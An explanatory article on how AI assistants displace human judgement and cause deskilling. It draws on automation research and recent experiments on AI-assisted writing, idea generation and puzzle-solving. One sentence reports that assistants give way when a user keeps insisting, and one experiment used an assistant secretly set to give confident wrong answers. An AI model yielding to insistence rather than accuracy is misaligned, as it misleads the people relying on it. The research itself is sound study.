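# Deskilling and the displacement of human judgement in human-AI collaboration

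## What displacement and deskilling are

Displacement and deskilling are two ways a person's part in work can shrink when an AI system shares it. Displacement happens within a single task, when the person's ideas or decisions stop affecting the result because the AI's take their place. Deskilling happens over a longer time, as the person loses a skill because they no longer practise it. Both words apply to many kinds of machine, but the current debate is mostly about assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These run on large language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites Pew Research Center surveys in which 21% of US workers said by late 2025 that they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier.

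### The terms

Displacement happens when an AI's output settles a decision in place of a person's own judgement. For example, a policy officer who favours option B asks an assistant for a draft memo, gets a well-argued case for option A, and sends it up with only minor edits. The term refers to where the decision came from, and displacement isn't necessarily bad. The memo may be good, and option A may even be the better choice. If she had weighed the case for A against her own reasons and changed her mind, her judgement would still have settled the matter.

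Only someone who already has a skill can be deskilled. For example, a bookkeeper who used to reconcile accounts by hand might use software for ten years and find that she can no longer do it herself. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a study found that accountants had forgotten several routine tasks by the time they lost their automated system.

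Never-skilling is the failure to learn a skill because an AI did the work the person would have learned from. A trainee solicitor whose AI assistant summarises every contract never learns to spot a dangerous clause herself. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Scientific American that such people perform well because "they're basically borrowing skills from the AI". The trainee never had the skill, so nobody will see a decline in her work.

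Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to an external aid, as a nurse does when she sets a phone alarm for a patient's next dose instead of remembering the time. People have done this for as long as they have written things down. Margondai and colleagues, citing a 2016 review by Risko and Gilbert, write that offloading improves performance on the task at hand but weakens unaided memory and skill for whatever the person handed over. People also often choose what to offload based on mistaken beliefs about their own abilities.

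Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. For example, a dispatcher sends a van down the route on her screen although the traffic bulletin on her desk lists part of that route as closed. Automation bias has led to displacement in this case because her own information had no effect on the result. A nurse who sets an alarm offloads something without losing any say, since she decides what the alarm is for and when it should ring.

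### Why the two need separate treatment

Displacement and deskilling do not always occur together. People can keep their skill after their judgement has dropped out of the work, or lose a skill and still have control. Ordinary jobs provide examples of either one alone, both together, and neither.

| | The person keeps the skill | The person's skill has faded |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI's judgement decides the result** | An experienced editor waves through a machine-written draft on a busy afternoon. She could write a better one tomorrow. | A claims handler has accepted the system's valuations for six years and can no longer value a claim without it. |
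| **The person's judgement decides the result** | An engineer sketches a design, asks an assistant to look for faults, and keeps or rejects each comment on its merits. She still does the load calculations herself every week. | A shopkeeper's arithmetic has faded since he took up a spreadsheet, but he still sets every price and places every order. |

Displacement and deskilling call for different responses. A training course would not help the editor, who already has the skill. She needs a less crowded afternoon, or a rule that she writes her own outline first. The shopkeeper would need practice to recover his arithmetic, though he may reasonably not want to. A manager who tested people only with the software switched off would pass the editor and fail the shopkeeper, even though the editor is the one whose judgement is missing from the work.

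Over time, displacement and deskilling may make each other worse. An editor who approves drafts every afternoon without scrutiny stops practising, and a claims handler who cannot value a claim has no figure to compare with the system's. Research on industrial automation gives good reasons to expect the first effect. It also shows that skilled people defer to machines, so loss of skill is not the only reason people defer.

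### The older argument from automation research

The classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* by Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London. The paper discusses process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, where automatic control had taken over normal running and a human operator stood by for trouble. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. Designers automate what they know how to and leave operators the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks that usually includes the hardest one, taking over when the automatic system fails.

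Routine work used to prepare operators to take over when something went wrong. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how large an adjustment to make and when. An operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may therefore have become, in effect, inexperienced, yet still has to take over when a fault makes the job require more skill than usual.

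Bainbridge also argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, that they build up working knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens, and that they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". She was describing never-skilling, four decades before the same concern was raised about trainee programmers.

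She also identified a loss separate from the fading of skill. A person in manual control keeps a mental picture of the current state of the process, including predictions and decisions already taken. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. Someone who has only been standing by lacks this picture, however expert they are, and has very little information to go on if they must act quickly. The editor with a machine-written draft is in a similar position. She could judge the argument well if she had worked through the material, but she has not, and she has a deadline to meet.

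Asking the operator to supervise the machine does not solve the problem. Bainbridge asked on what basis a person could reject a computer's decision if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do. At best, the operator can judge whether a decision looks acceptable. An operator who follows a computer's suggestions also reacts more slowly than one who works out the sequence himself, and gets no practice in being "intelligent", as she put it. Her last irony is that the most successful automation may need the largest spending on human training, because operators get the least practice on the systems that fail least often.

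The paper is five pages long and reports no experiment of its own, and some of its claims are better supported than others. She cited studies showing that practised and unpractised operators differ, and that people cannot watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. Her claim about later generations was a forecast. Some of the research she cited pointed the other way. Pilots flying on autopilot reported planning in less depth in abnormal weather and other outside conditions, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, apparently because the autopilot freed them to think. Later work on pilots, summarised by Margondai and colleagues, found that manual flying skills were largely intact and that the damage was to situation awareness, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Her argument about physical skill has thus held up less well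 than her argument about thinking, which is the one that matters for office work. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) still used her ironies to examine three fields in which people depend on complex technology.

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched the process back to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She did not give enough detail to tell whether the operators were obstructing a good system or sensibly practising their skills, but the story shows that people can rely on a machine too little as well as too much. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, defined four terms that help describe such cases. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads operators to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect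 of automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate functions without proper regard for the effect on human performance.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each of the two operator errors. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of their benefit. With AI assistants, the corresponding terms are overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and underreliance (rejecting it when it is right).

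According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse is commonly caused by false alarms from systems whose designers overlooked how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and a detector catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of the normal hours. Operators will then hear about ten false alarms for every real one. An operator who learns to ignore that detector is responding to experience, so being told to trust the technology will not help much.

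Abuse is the most useful category for someone running a collaboration, because it focuses on whoever arranged the work rather than on the operator. When designers automate whatever they can, the human role becomes a by-product of the automation, as Bainbridge also complained. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse by managers can promote both misuse and disuse by staff. They also found that people differ so much that it is difficult to predict who will use automation and when.

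Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and used attention to explain why competent people fail to check automated systems. Complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. When the aid is imperfect, automation bias leads to omission errors, where the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where the person acts on wrong advice. The review treats complacency and bias as overlapping effects, with attention central to both.

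In the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and they concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. This is the best evidence that displacement can occur without deskilling, since an expert whose skills are intact can still let a wrong answer through when busy. The studies predate language models, and the finding about instructions does not prove that nothing works. If divided attention is a large part of the cause, changing the workload and the design of the task is more promising than reminding people to be careful.

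### What generative AI changes

Earlier tools, such as filing systems and spreadsheets, mostly took over storage, calculation or control. Even an autopilot holds a course that the pilot has chosen. Generative AI systems also compose text, arguments and plans. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher at the Hanken School of Economics who led the study of accountants, told Scientific American that these are the first tools to automate "various cognitive faculties around thinking and interpretation". This matters for displacement because a system that proposes what to do, as well as helping to do it, can replace more of what a person would have contributed.

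It is less certain that generative systems differ from older aids in how they affect deskilling. Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that they do, because older aids left the composition of thought to the human, whereas generative systems take it over and adapt to the user as they do so. They describe the support for this hypothesis as early and methodologically limited. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that other tools involve intermediate steps that a chatbot can remove. A spreadsheet formula makes an assumption visible, a programming language forces its user to state exactly what they want, and a search engine returns sources that the reader has to compare. A chatbot replaces these steps with one finished answer, so the user may never do them.

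That argument is persuasive about how people commonly use chatbots, but less so about how they could use them. A user can ask for the formula, the sources or three rival outlines, and Ghosh and colleagues exempt specialised assistants that preserve traditional workflows and require expert knowledge. Bainbridge raised an older version of their worry when she wondered how much an operator would learn from a display so well designed that he could take it in without thinking. She offered this as speculation, and the claim about chatbots is best read with the same caution.

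Experience with earlier tools gives reason to doubt that skills must suffer. Plato condemned writing because he thought it would weaken memory, and few people now think that literacy made humanity duller. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That result concerns ageing and technology in general, so it is little evidence of whether an accountant keeps her skills. The calculator studies are more relevant, but a pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, and a generative system can do that too. The older evidence therefore leaves the question open, and only studies of people working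 with the new systems can answer it.

### Questions for judging a collaboration

Someone who has to decide whether a particular collaboration is sound can start with what happens in a single task and go on to what happens to the people over time:

1. By what route does the AI's output take the place of the person's ideas here, and how much do its speed and fluency contribute?
2. When the person and the AI differ, whose judgement gives way?
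3. Does the person who signs off the result really check it, and could they stop it?
4. Does the pair do better than the person alone, and better than the AI alone?
5. How well do experienced people now do the work with the AI taken away?
6. Are beginners learning the work, or only completing it?
7. Which of this reliance is healthy, and would the people concerned approve of it after thinking it over?
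8. How could the order and division of the work give human judgement more effect?
9. What should the assistant itself do differently?
10. How strong is the evidence behind each of these answers?

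## How speed and fluency push out the human contribution

The policy officer who favoured option B ended up sending a case for option A, although nobody had overruled her. One account explains this in six steps. The assistant's draft arrives before she has worked out her own view. It frames everything that follows, and she judges it instead of writing her own. Because the draft is polished, it seems fully thought through, so she ends up editing only the wording. Each passage she accepts then becomes part of the text the assistant works from, and the memo moves towards whatever the model tends to write. Studies of people writing with AI support some of these steps well and others only weakly.

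### The draft arrives first and sets the frame

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied the early steps people take when writing short opinion pieces on whether social media is good for society. The writing assistant offered text at the cursor whenever a writer stopped typing for about two seconds, and the researchers set it to argue either for or against social media. Nineteen people wrote a piece and then watched a replay of their session with an interviewer, who paused it to ask what they had been thinking. The team also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment.

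A writer who stops for two seconds is often working out what to say next. One participant was still framing a sentence when the suggestion appeared. Another, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The logged sessions lasted about 250 seconds on average, and suggestions were on the screen for about 110 of those seconds. The researchers estimated that this would have been 72 seconds if people had paused only as much as they do when writing alone. They attribute the other 37 to 42 seconds to reading and judging suggestions. This helps to explain why people finished only about 7.5% sooner even though they took 31% of their text from the assistant.

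The suggestions also influenced what people wrote about. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that it appeared in the essay were about four times as high, and still 1.65 times as high in the text that people typed themselves. Rejected suggestions could also affect the choice of topics. One writer who disliked the assistant's cheerful stance began arguing against its points, and so wrote about topics it had raised.

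These odds probably overstate the influence. This kind of assistant continues what is already on the page, so someone who has begun to write about loneliness will see suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues say their work is not strictly causal. The difference between the two groups of writers is harder to explain this way, because the experimenters decided which assistant each person got.

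The logs came from an experiment with 1,506 people, reported by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. The assistant's slant affected the opinions participants expressed in their posts, which 500 independent judges assessed, and in a survey afterwards. Bhat and colleagues reanalysed the same sessions, so the logs help explain that result but do not independently replicate it. Bhat and colleagues cite one other study as evidence that slanted assistants change people's minds on a range of social issues. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines whether AI help changes how readers see writers and their views.

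The suggestions in the logged sessions were all short, whereas the policy officer gets a whole memo at once. A full draft plausibly has more influence on how people frame the question, since it presents the options, their order and the conclusion together. However, neither experiment compared giving people a full draft before they had thought the question through with giving it to them afterwards.

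### Judging takes the place of composing

Once a suggestion is on the page, writers tend to ask whether they agree with it instead of what they think. One participant in the interviews said that coming up with a sentence took more effort than reading one and deciding whether to agree. Some people accepted a sentence just because it did not contradict anything they meant to say. Another participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

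Each of those decisions was reasonable, but the writer was choosing only from points the assistant had offered, and if those points all favor one side, the essay will be one-sided even if each is true. In the same way, a memo could make only correct statements about option A and still be one-sided. The writers nevertheless felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One cited the suggestions they had turned down as evidence that the assistant had not influenced them.

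Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, tested what changes when people do more or less of the composing. They asked 486 people in the UK to suggest new uses for car features such as cameras and speakers. In the model-led version, a person typed an idea of at most ten words, GPT-4.1 rewrote and expanded it, and the person could then edit the result. In two human-led versions, the person developed the idea with help from either the model's suggestions or its analogies and questions. A fourth group used an ordinary chatbot, and a fifth had no AI.

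Four people with experience in a carmaker's innovation department rated each idea for originality and usefulness. The researchers measured diversity by converting each idea into numbers that represent its meaning and calculating its distance from the other ideas in its group. Participants rated how much the idea felt like their own, from 1 to 7, and how demanding the work was, from 0 to 100.

| Who did what | Quality | Diversity | Ownership | Workload |
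|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Model asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Model made suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Rewriting by the model raised quality by about half a standard deviation over working alone, but it also produced the most similar ideas. Questions raised quality by about a third of a standard deviation and produced much more varied ideas. Suggestions and the ordinary chatbot did not reliably improve quality.

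The researchers also read 20 conversations from each AI group to see how much people had added. In the model-led group, 90% accepted the rewrite without developing it further. In the question group, everyone built substantially on the exchange, and 40% added a new idea of their own. For example, one person started with the idea of using car cameras for video calls, learned from the model that the cameras worked in low light and infrared, and turned the idea into a security system. The sample is small, and the ten-word limit was meant to ensure that the model did most of the work, but people were still free to rework the result.

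A person who only gives feedback may have little effect on the text. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed short stories through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories a different person did each stage, for others GPT-4 Turbo did them all, and for the rest people filled one role and the model did everything else. The study covered 427 stories and 333 human contributors, and separate raters scored the stories for creativity on a seven-point scale. When people only reviewed, the stories scored well (5.33) but were no more varied than those the model wrote alone. According to Li and colleagues, the revisers took up little of the reviewers' advice.

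### Polished prose reads as finished thought

Several of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed admired the assistant's prose regardless of what it argued. One thought its vocabulary and sentence structure made it sound like someone who had researched the topic, and added "that's why I kinda started believing in it". The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, now an old model, and the researchers had told it which side to take.

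People have some reason to treat clear prose as a sign of careful thought. A colleague who hands over a clear, well-organised memo has usually spent time on the problem, because it is hard to write clearly about something without understanding it. An AI assistant can write just as clearly for whichever option its user names, so the clarity of its prose is a much weaker sign that anyone has weighed the options.

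The evidence for this step is thin. The interviews show that some people treat fluency as a sign of expertise, and Bhat and colleagues link this to older research in which people judged material more favourably when it was easy to process. But they did not vary fluency while holding the content constant, so their study cannot show how much difference fluency makes. Three of the 19 writers, including the trained writer, also resisted the suggestions and found them intrusive throughout, and one of the three dismissed them as unoriginal.

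### Edits shrink to wording

Writers in the same interviews often changed a suggestion after accepting it, but mostly they shortened it or put it in their own words. One described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently". Another cut "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they were not sure the benefits outweighed the harms. That edit changed the claim but stayed within the assistant's framing.

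Even when writers reword a model's draft, they may recover less of their own style than they think. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people produced texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apology letters. They wrote some of these alone. For the others, a model drafted about 150 words from details they supplied, and they edited the draft to sound like themselves. The researchers then compared the texts using software that represents an author's style as numbers.

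Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the edited texts remained much closer to the model's style than to what the same people wrote alone. They also resembled one another more than unaided texts did. Yet participants judged their edited drafts to be as much in their own style as their unaided writing. The software that compared the texts may have picked up features that people don't care about, and the texts came from different tasks, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. The study also provides little evidence about substance because the participants' job was to fix the style, although they reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts.

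Li and colleagues found evidence against this step. When people did both revisions of an AI-written story, the diversity score rose by 0.23 to about 0.40, compared with 0.19 for all-AI stories and 0.53 for all-human ones, so the revisers must have changed much more than a few phrases. These stories had the lowest average creativity rating (4.54) of the chains that mixed human and AI work, although the difference from the all-AI chains was not statistically reliable.

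The revisers had up to about 15 minutes for a story of a few hundred words, written reviews, and an instruction to add their own creativity. The policy officer, with a deadline and a draft that already looks finished, has none of these. People can clearly rework an AI draft in depth, but whether they do may depend on time and instructions, and Li and colleagues did not vary either.

### Drift over many turns

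A language model produces each new passage from the text so far, including its own earlier passages. If the officer accepts an opening paragraph on the costs of option B, the next paragraph is likely to continue in that direction. She may also start using her prompts to ask for improvements to that argument.

Single sessions provide some direct evidence of this. One participant told Bhat and colleagues that a suggestion had turned their thoughts to the disadvantages of social media, and that they then thought less about the advantages. The same person read the first few suggestions in full, then began accepting them without reading to the end, and a second participant described a similar change. These changes happened within essays of roughly a hundred words. The three writers who disliked the assistant became more frustrated as they went on, so longer use does not always bring more acceptance.

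Maier and colleagues compared each person's first idea with the final version and found that ideas became more alike after the model rewrote them and more varied after it asked questions. In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for students, and some of them went through several rounds in which the model led. Their ideas did not converge as ideas had after a single rewrite, so more rounds do not necessarily make ideas more alike. But these people felt less ownership of their ideas than those who had a single rewrite. The question group's sense of ownership was 1.33 standard deviations higher than that of the group with several model-led rounds, and 0.49 higher than that of the single-rewrite group.

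In the story chains, variety that came from a human plan or draft fell by 0.04 and 0.076 respectively as the model revised the text. Li and colleagues attribute this to the AI, but the all-human chains lost even more (0.11). Revision by anyone can make stories more alike, sometimes for good reason. In one all-human chain, a reviser brought a draft that had strayed from the prompt back to it, and the story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. Each stage also had a new contributor with no memory of the previous one, so the chains are only a rough guide to one person's long session with an assistant.

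The opening may matter because a partner that mainly rewords will tend to preserve the ideas it receives, whoever supplied them. A second language model classified every change in the stories from the all-human and all-AI chains. Rewording made up 44% of the AI contributors' changes, while human contributors more often removed story elements or changed their role. This explanation fits the finding that final stories were more varied when people had written the plan (0.358) than when they had written the draft from an AI's plan (0.278).

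### How this differs from a brainstorming group

Psychologists studied a similar kind of interruption long before AI assistants. People who brainstorm together produce fewer ideas than the same number of people who work separately and then pool their lists. There were three main explanations: members fear criticism, leave the effort to others, or lose ideas while they wait for a turn to speak, which is known as production blocking. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) tested all three in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*. Expecting an evaluation did reduce people's output when they worked alone, but when Diehl and Stroebe manipulated blocking directly, it accounted for most of the loss in groups.

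Later reviews, including *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), also treat production blocking as the major cause. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed that a delay between having an idea and expressing it interferes with producing more ideas, and they studied this by imposing delays on individuals at computers. A writer who has to read someone else's sentence before finishing their own faces a similar delay.

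The comparison between working in a group and writing with an AI assistant fails in several ways. Nobody working with an assistant has to wait for a turn, and the trained writer kept suggestions away by typing quickly. Writers lose attention instead, because they read suggestions when they would otherwise be thinking. Leaving the effort to others can explain only a minor part of the loss in groups, but people who write with AI openly say that they accept suggestions to save effort.

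The two lines of research also measure different things. Blocking leaves a brainstorming group with fewer ideas. An assistant adds ideas, so a session can end with more and better ones even though fewer come from the person. A manager who counted ideas would therefore notice blocking but not displacement.

### Where AI drafts helped

AI drafts often raised quality. The model's rewrites had the highest quality ratings in both experiments by Maier and colleagues, and all-AI stories scored 5.10 for creativity, against 4.35 for all-human ones. Human drafts written from an AI's plan also improved after the model revised them.

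Some of this gain may come from presentation. In the product experiment, students rated the rewritten ideas higher for quality than ideas developed without AI, but said they were slightly less likely to buy the products (2.24 against 2.34). Maier and colleagues did not test whether that difference was reliable. The raters also read text that a model had expanded and polished, which could have influenced them.

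The effect on variety depended on the task as well as the AI's role. Suggestions had no reliable advantage over rewriting for the car ideas, but they made the ideas for student products much more varied, by about one standard deviation. Assistants can also raise points a person would have missed. One of the opinion writers said they would never have thought of misinformation or hate speech unprompted.

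Findings on ownership are less favourable, though not in every study. In the car experiment, people felt the most ownership when they had no AI. *Nonslop* (Edwards and Togelius, 2026) cites earlier research in which AI assistance increased ownership and satisfaction, particularly for novices and for structured tasks such as summaries. Baumler and colleagues found that 58 of their 81 participants would prefer to edit an AI draft in future even when style mattered, while 20 would rather write alone. People may reasonably value the help, but their sense of ownership is poor evidence of whose ideas are in the text.

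### Signs in a transcript or version history

A manager or a writer can look for displacement in the record of a session. For the memo, they would list the recommendation, the reasons for it and the options it rules out, then find where each first appears. If the officer's notes and prompts contain only the topic, and the recommendation and every reason first appear in the assistant's replies, the assistant produced the core ideas. This does not prove displacement, because she may have considered those ideas and agreed. Evidence that she considered them might include a question about a weak point, a comparison with option B, or a reason of her own.

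The next check is how much of the first AI draft survives in the final version. Comparing the points in each measures this better than counting shared words, since someone can rephrase every sentence without changing the argument. In the logged essays, the suggested topics also appeared in text that people had typed themselves. Li and colleagues counted something as an element of a story if removing it would change a one-clause summary. The same test works for a memo. If a one-sentence summary of the first draft still fits the final version, the frame has survived.

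The person's edits then need sorting by whether they touch the substance. The categories that Li and colleagues used for stories adapt easily to other documents:

| Kind of edit | Example in the memo | Effect on the substance |
|---|---|---|
| Reword | She changes "assistance" to "help". | None |
| Elaborate | She adds a local figure to an argument for option A. | Small, as it supports a point already there |
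| Remove | She deletes a claim about delays under option B because she knows it is wrong. | Changes the case |
| Transform | She turns a minor risk of option A into the main objection. | Changes the case |
| Originate | She adds an option that the assistant left out. | Changes the case |

The kind of edits people make matters more than the number. A person can make twenty changes of wording without altering the assistant's argument, but a single deletion can reverse its recommendation. Sorting edits by kind takes some judgement. In a study by Maier and colleagues, two trained raters scored how far people had developed their ideas, and they agreed well but not perfectly.

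A session record also begins with the first prompt, so an officer who thought about the options for a week can leave the same transcript as one who never thought about them. If an officer writes down her preference and her reasons before the session, a reviewer can see what changed and ask her why.

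## Finding out whose judgement gives way

The policy officer's version history shows where the case for option A came from, but not who would have backed down if she and the assistant had openly disagreed, because she never told the assistant her own view. To find that out, a manager needs cases where the person and the AI disagree and somebody knows which one is right.

When a person and an AI disagree, the person may adopt the AI's answer, the AI may adopt the person's, or both may keep their own. In experiments, people who ask an assistant for an answer usually adopt it, even when it is wrong. Assistants tend to give way when a user keeps insisting, and more easily on questions where their answers already vary. People are most likely to keep an independent view when they do not consult the AI, or when they have information it lacks.

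### When the assistant is wrong

Three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provide the most direct evidence that people's judgement gives way to AI. Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. The experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 answers, and Shaw and Nave preregistered them, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance.

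Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People in the AI groups could open a chat with GPT-4o on each question, and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation, and it sounded equally confident either way.

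In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with AI got 71.0% right when the assistant was set to be correct, 25 percentage points higher, and 31.5% right when it was set to be wrong, 14 points lower (the paper's abstract gives 15). These averages include the questions on which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total.

Access to the assistant also made people more confident. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 77 with AI and 65 without it, and confidence did not reliably fall as people received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every question, and their ratings did not differ reliably between questions where the assistant was right and those where it was wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which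 persists even when the advice is wrong and people are paid for accuracy.

### What the 80% and 73% figures count

Accounts of this research give two rates at which people accepted wrong answers, about 80% and about 73%. In the first experiment, when people opened the chat and the assistant was wrong, they gave its answer as their own 79.8% of the time.

The lower figure, 73.2%, pools all three experiments, including groups who had a time limit and groups who earned money for correct answers. In another 19.7% of these cases people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one, and in 7.1% they rejected it but still answered wrongly. Both the higher and the lower figure exclude questions on which people did not open the chat. In the first experiment people opened it on 52.8% of the questions where the assistant was wrong, so they consulted it and took its wrong answer on about 42% of all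 such questions.

These rates also overstate how often the assistant displaced a correct judgement. Its wrong answers were the mistakes people tend to make anyway, and people without AI got more than half the questions wrong. Someone who already thought the ball cost ten cents and then heard the same from the assistant would count as having surrendered.

If access to the chat made no difference on questions where people left it closed, the whole 14-point fall in accuracy came from the 53% of questions where they opened it. By this rough estimate, wrong advice led to about 27 fewer correct answers for every 100 consultations. That is a serious loss, but it is about a third of what one would infer from the 80% figure.

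### Time, rewards and personal differences

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per question. Without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Regular users of the assistant scored much higher than that when it was right (71.3%) and much lower when it was wrong (12.1%). Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit made people less selective about which advice they followed, but it did make errors harder to correct. In the pooled data, people under time pressure rejected the assistant's wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases.

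In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants without rewards or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

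Even so, wrong advice did a lot of harm. People given rewards and feedback got 45.5% of questions right when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% on the question they answered without it. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the money and the feedback. Most office work also lacks immediate feedback, and the policy officer may not find out for years whether option A was a mistake.

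Shaw and Nave also measured trust in AI, need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). In the pooled data, people one standard deviation above average in trust had about 4.4 times the odds of adopting a wrong answer rather than correcting it. Compared with people at the average, those odds were lower by about half for people one standard deviation above it in need for cognition, and by nearly two-thirds for people equally far above it in fluid intelligence.

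Trust was the more consistent predictor, since it predicted who followed the assistant in both of the first two experiments. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their answers may partly reflect how the session had gone. Fluid intelligence did not predict who followed the assistant in the second experiment. People who score highly on it are likely to be better at such puzzles, so they may have worked out the right answer themselves more often. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), which presents the research to managers, warns that the risk is greatest when the people keenest to use AI are also the least likely to question it.

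Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice. The assistant in their experiments was right only about half the time, hardly better than people managed alone, but participants could not have known this at the start. They may have expected it to be as reliable as the assistants they normally use. The puzzles were also unrelated to participants' jobs. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" and not a full picture of everyday AI use.

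### Losing what only the person knows

People can become more accurate with AI advice and still contribute less. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) used a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation to study what they call unique human knowledge, the things people know that an AI does not. AI advice made people's choices more accurate and more alike, but it reduced their unique knowledge. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups of people with AI advice did far worse than groups without it.

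Suppose nine people each judge a case correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their majority vote will be right about 90% of the time, because five or more of them will rarely be wrong at once. Now suppose an AI that is right 80% of the time advises all nine, and they always follow it. Each person's accuracy rises by ten points, but they now all make the same mistakes, so the vote is right only 80% of the time.

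The result depends on the size of the group. Three such people voting without AI would be right about 78% of the time, so they would gain slightly by following the AI. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) reports the same pattern from Fügener and colleagues' work, in which smaller groups benefit from AI but larger ones may do worse because they lose unique human knowledge. Real colleagues share training and habits, so they make some of the same mistakes even without AI. The loss in a real team would therefore usually be smaller than in this example.

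Unique knowledge also matters when one person works with one assistant, because it is often what lets the person notice that the assistant is wrong. The policy officer may know that a neighbouring council tried option A and abandoned it. If the assistant lacks this information, its draft will leave it out, however accurate its memos are on average. Medicine offers some evidence that people often have such knowledge. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI models outperformed 85% of human diagnosticians. Yet when the AI failed, humans often knew the correct diagnosis. A hospital that had trained its doctors to agree with the AI would have improved its average accuracy but lost many of those corrections.

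Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people use information that an AI lacks. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and predict whether each candidate should be hired. For 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. Participants always made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning.

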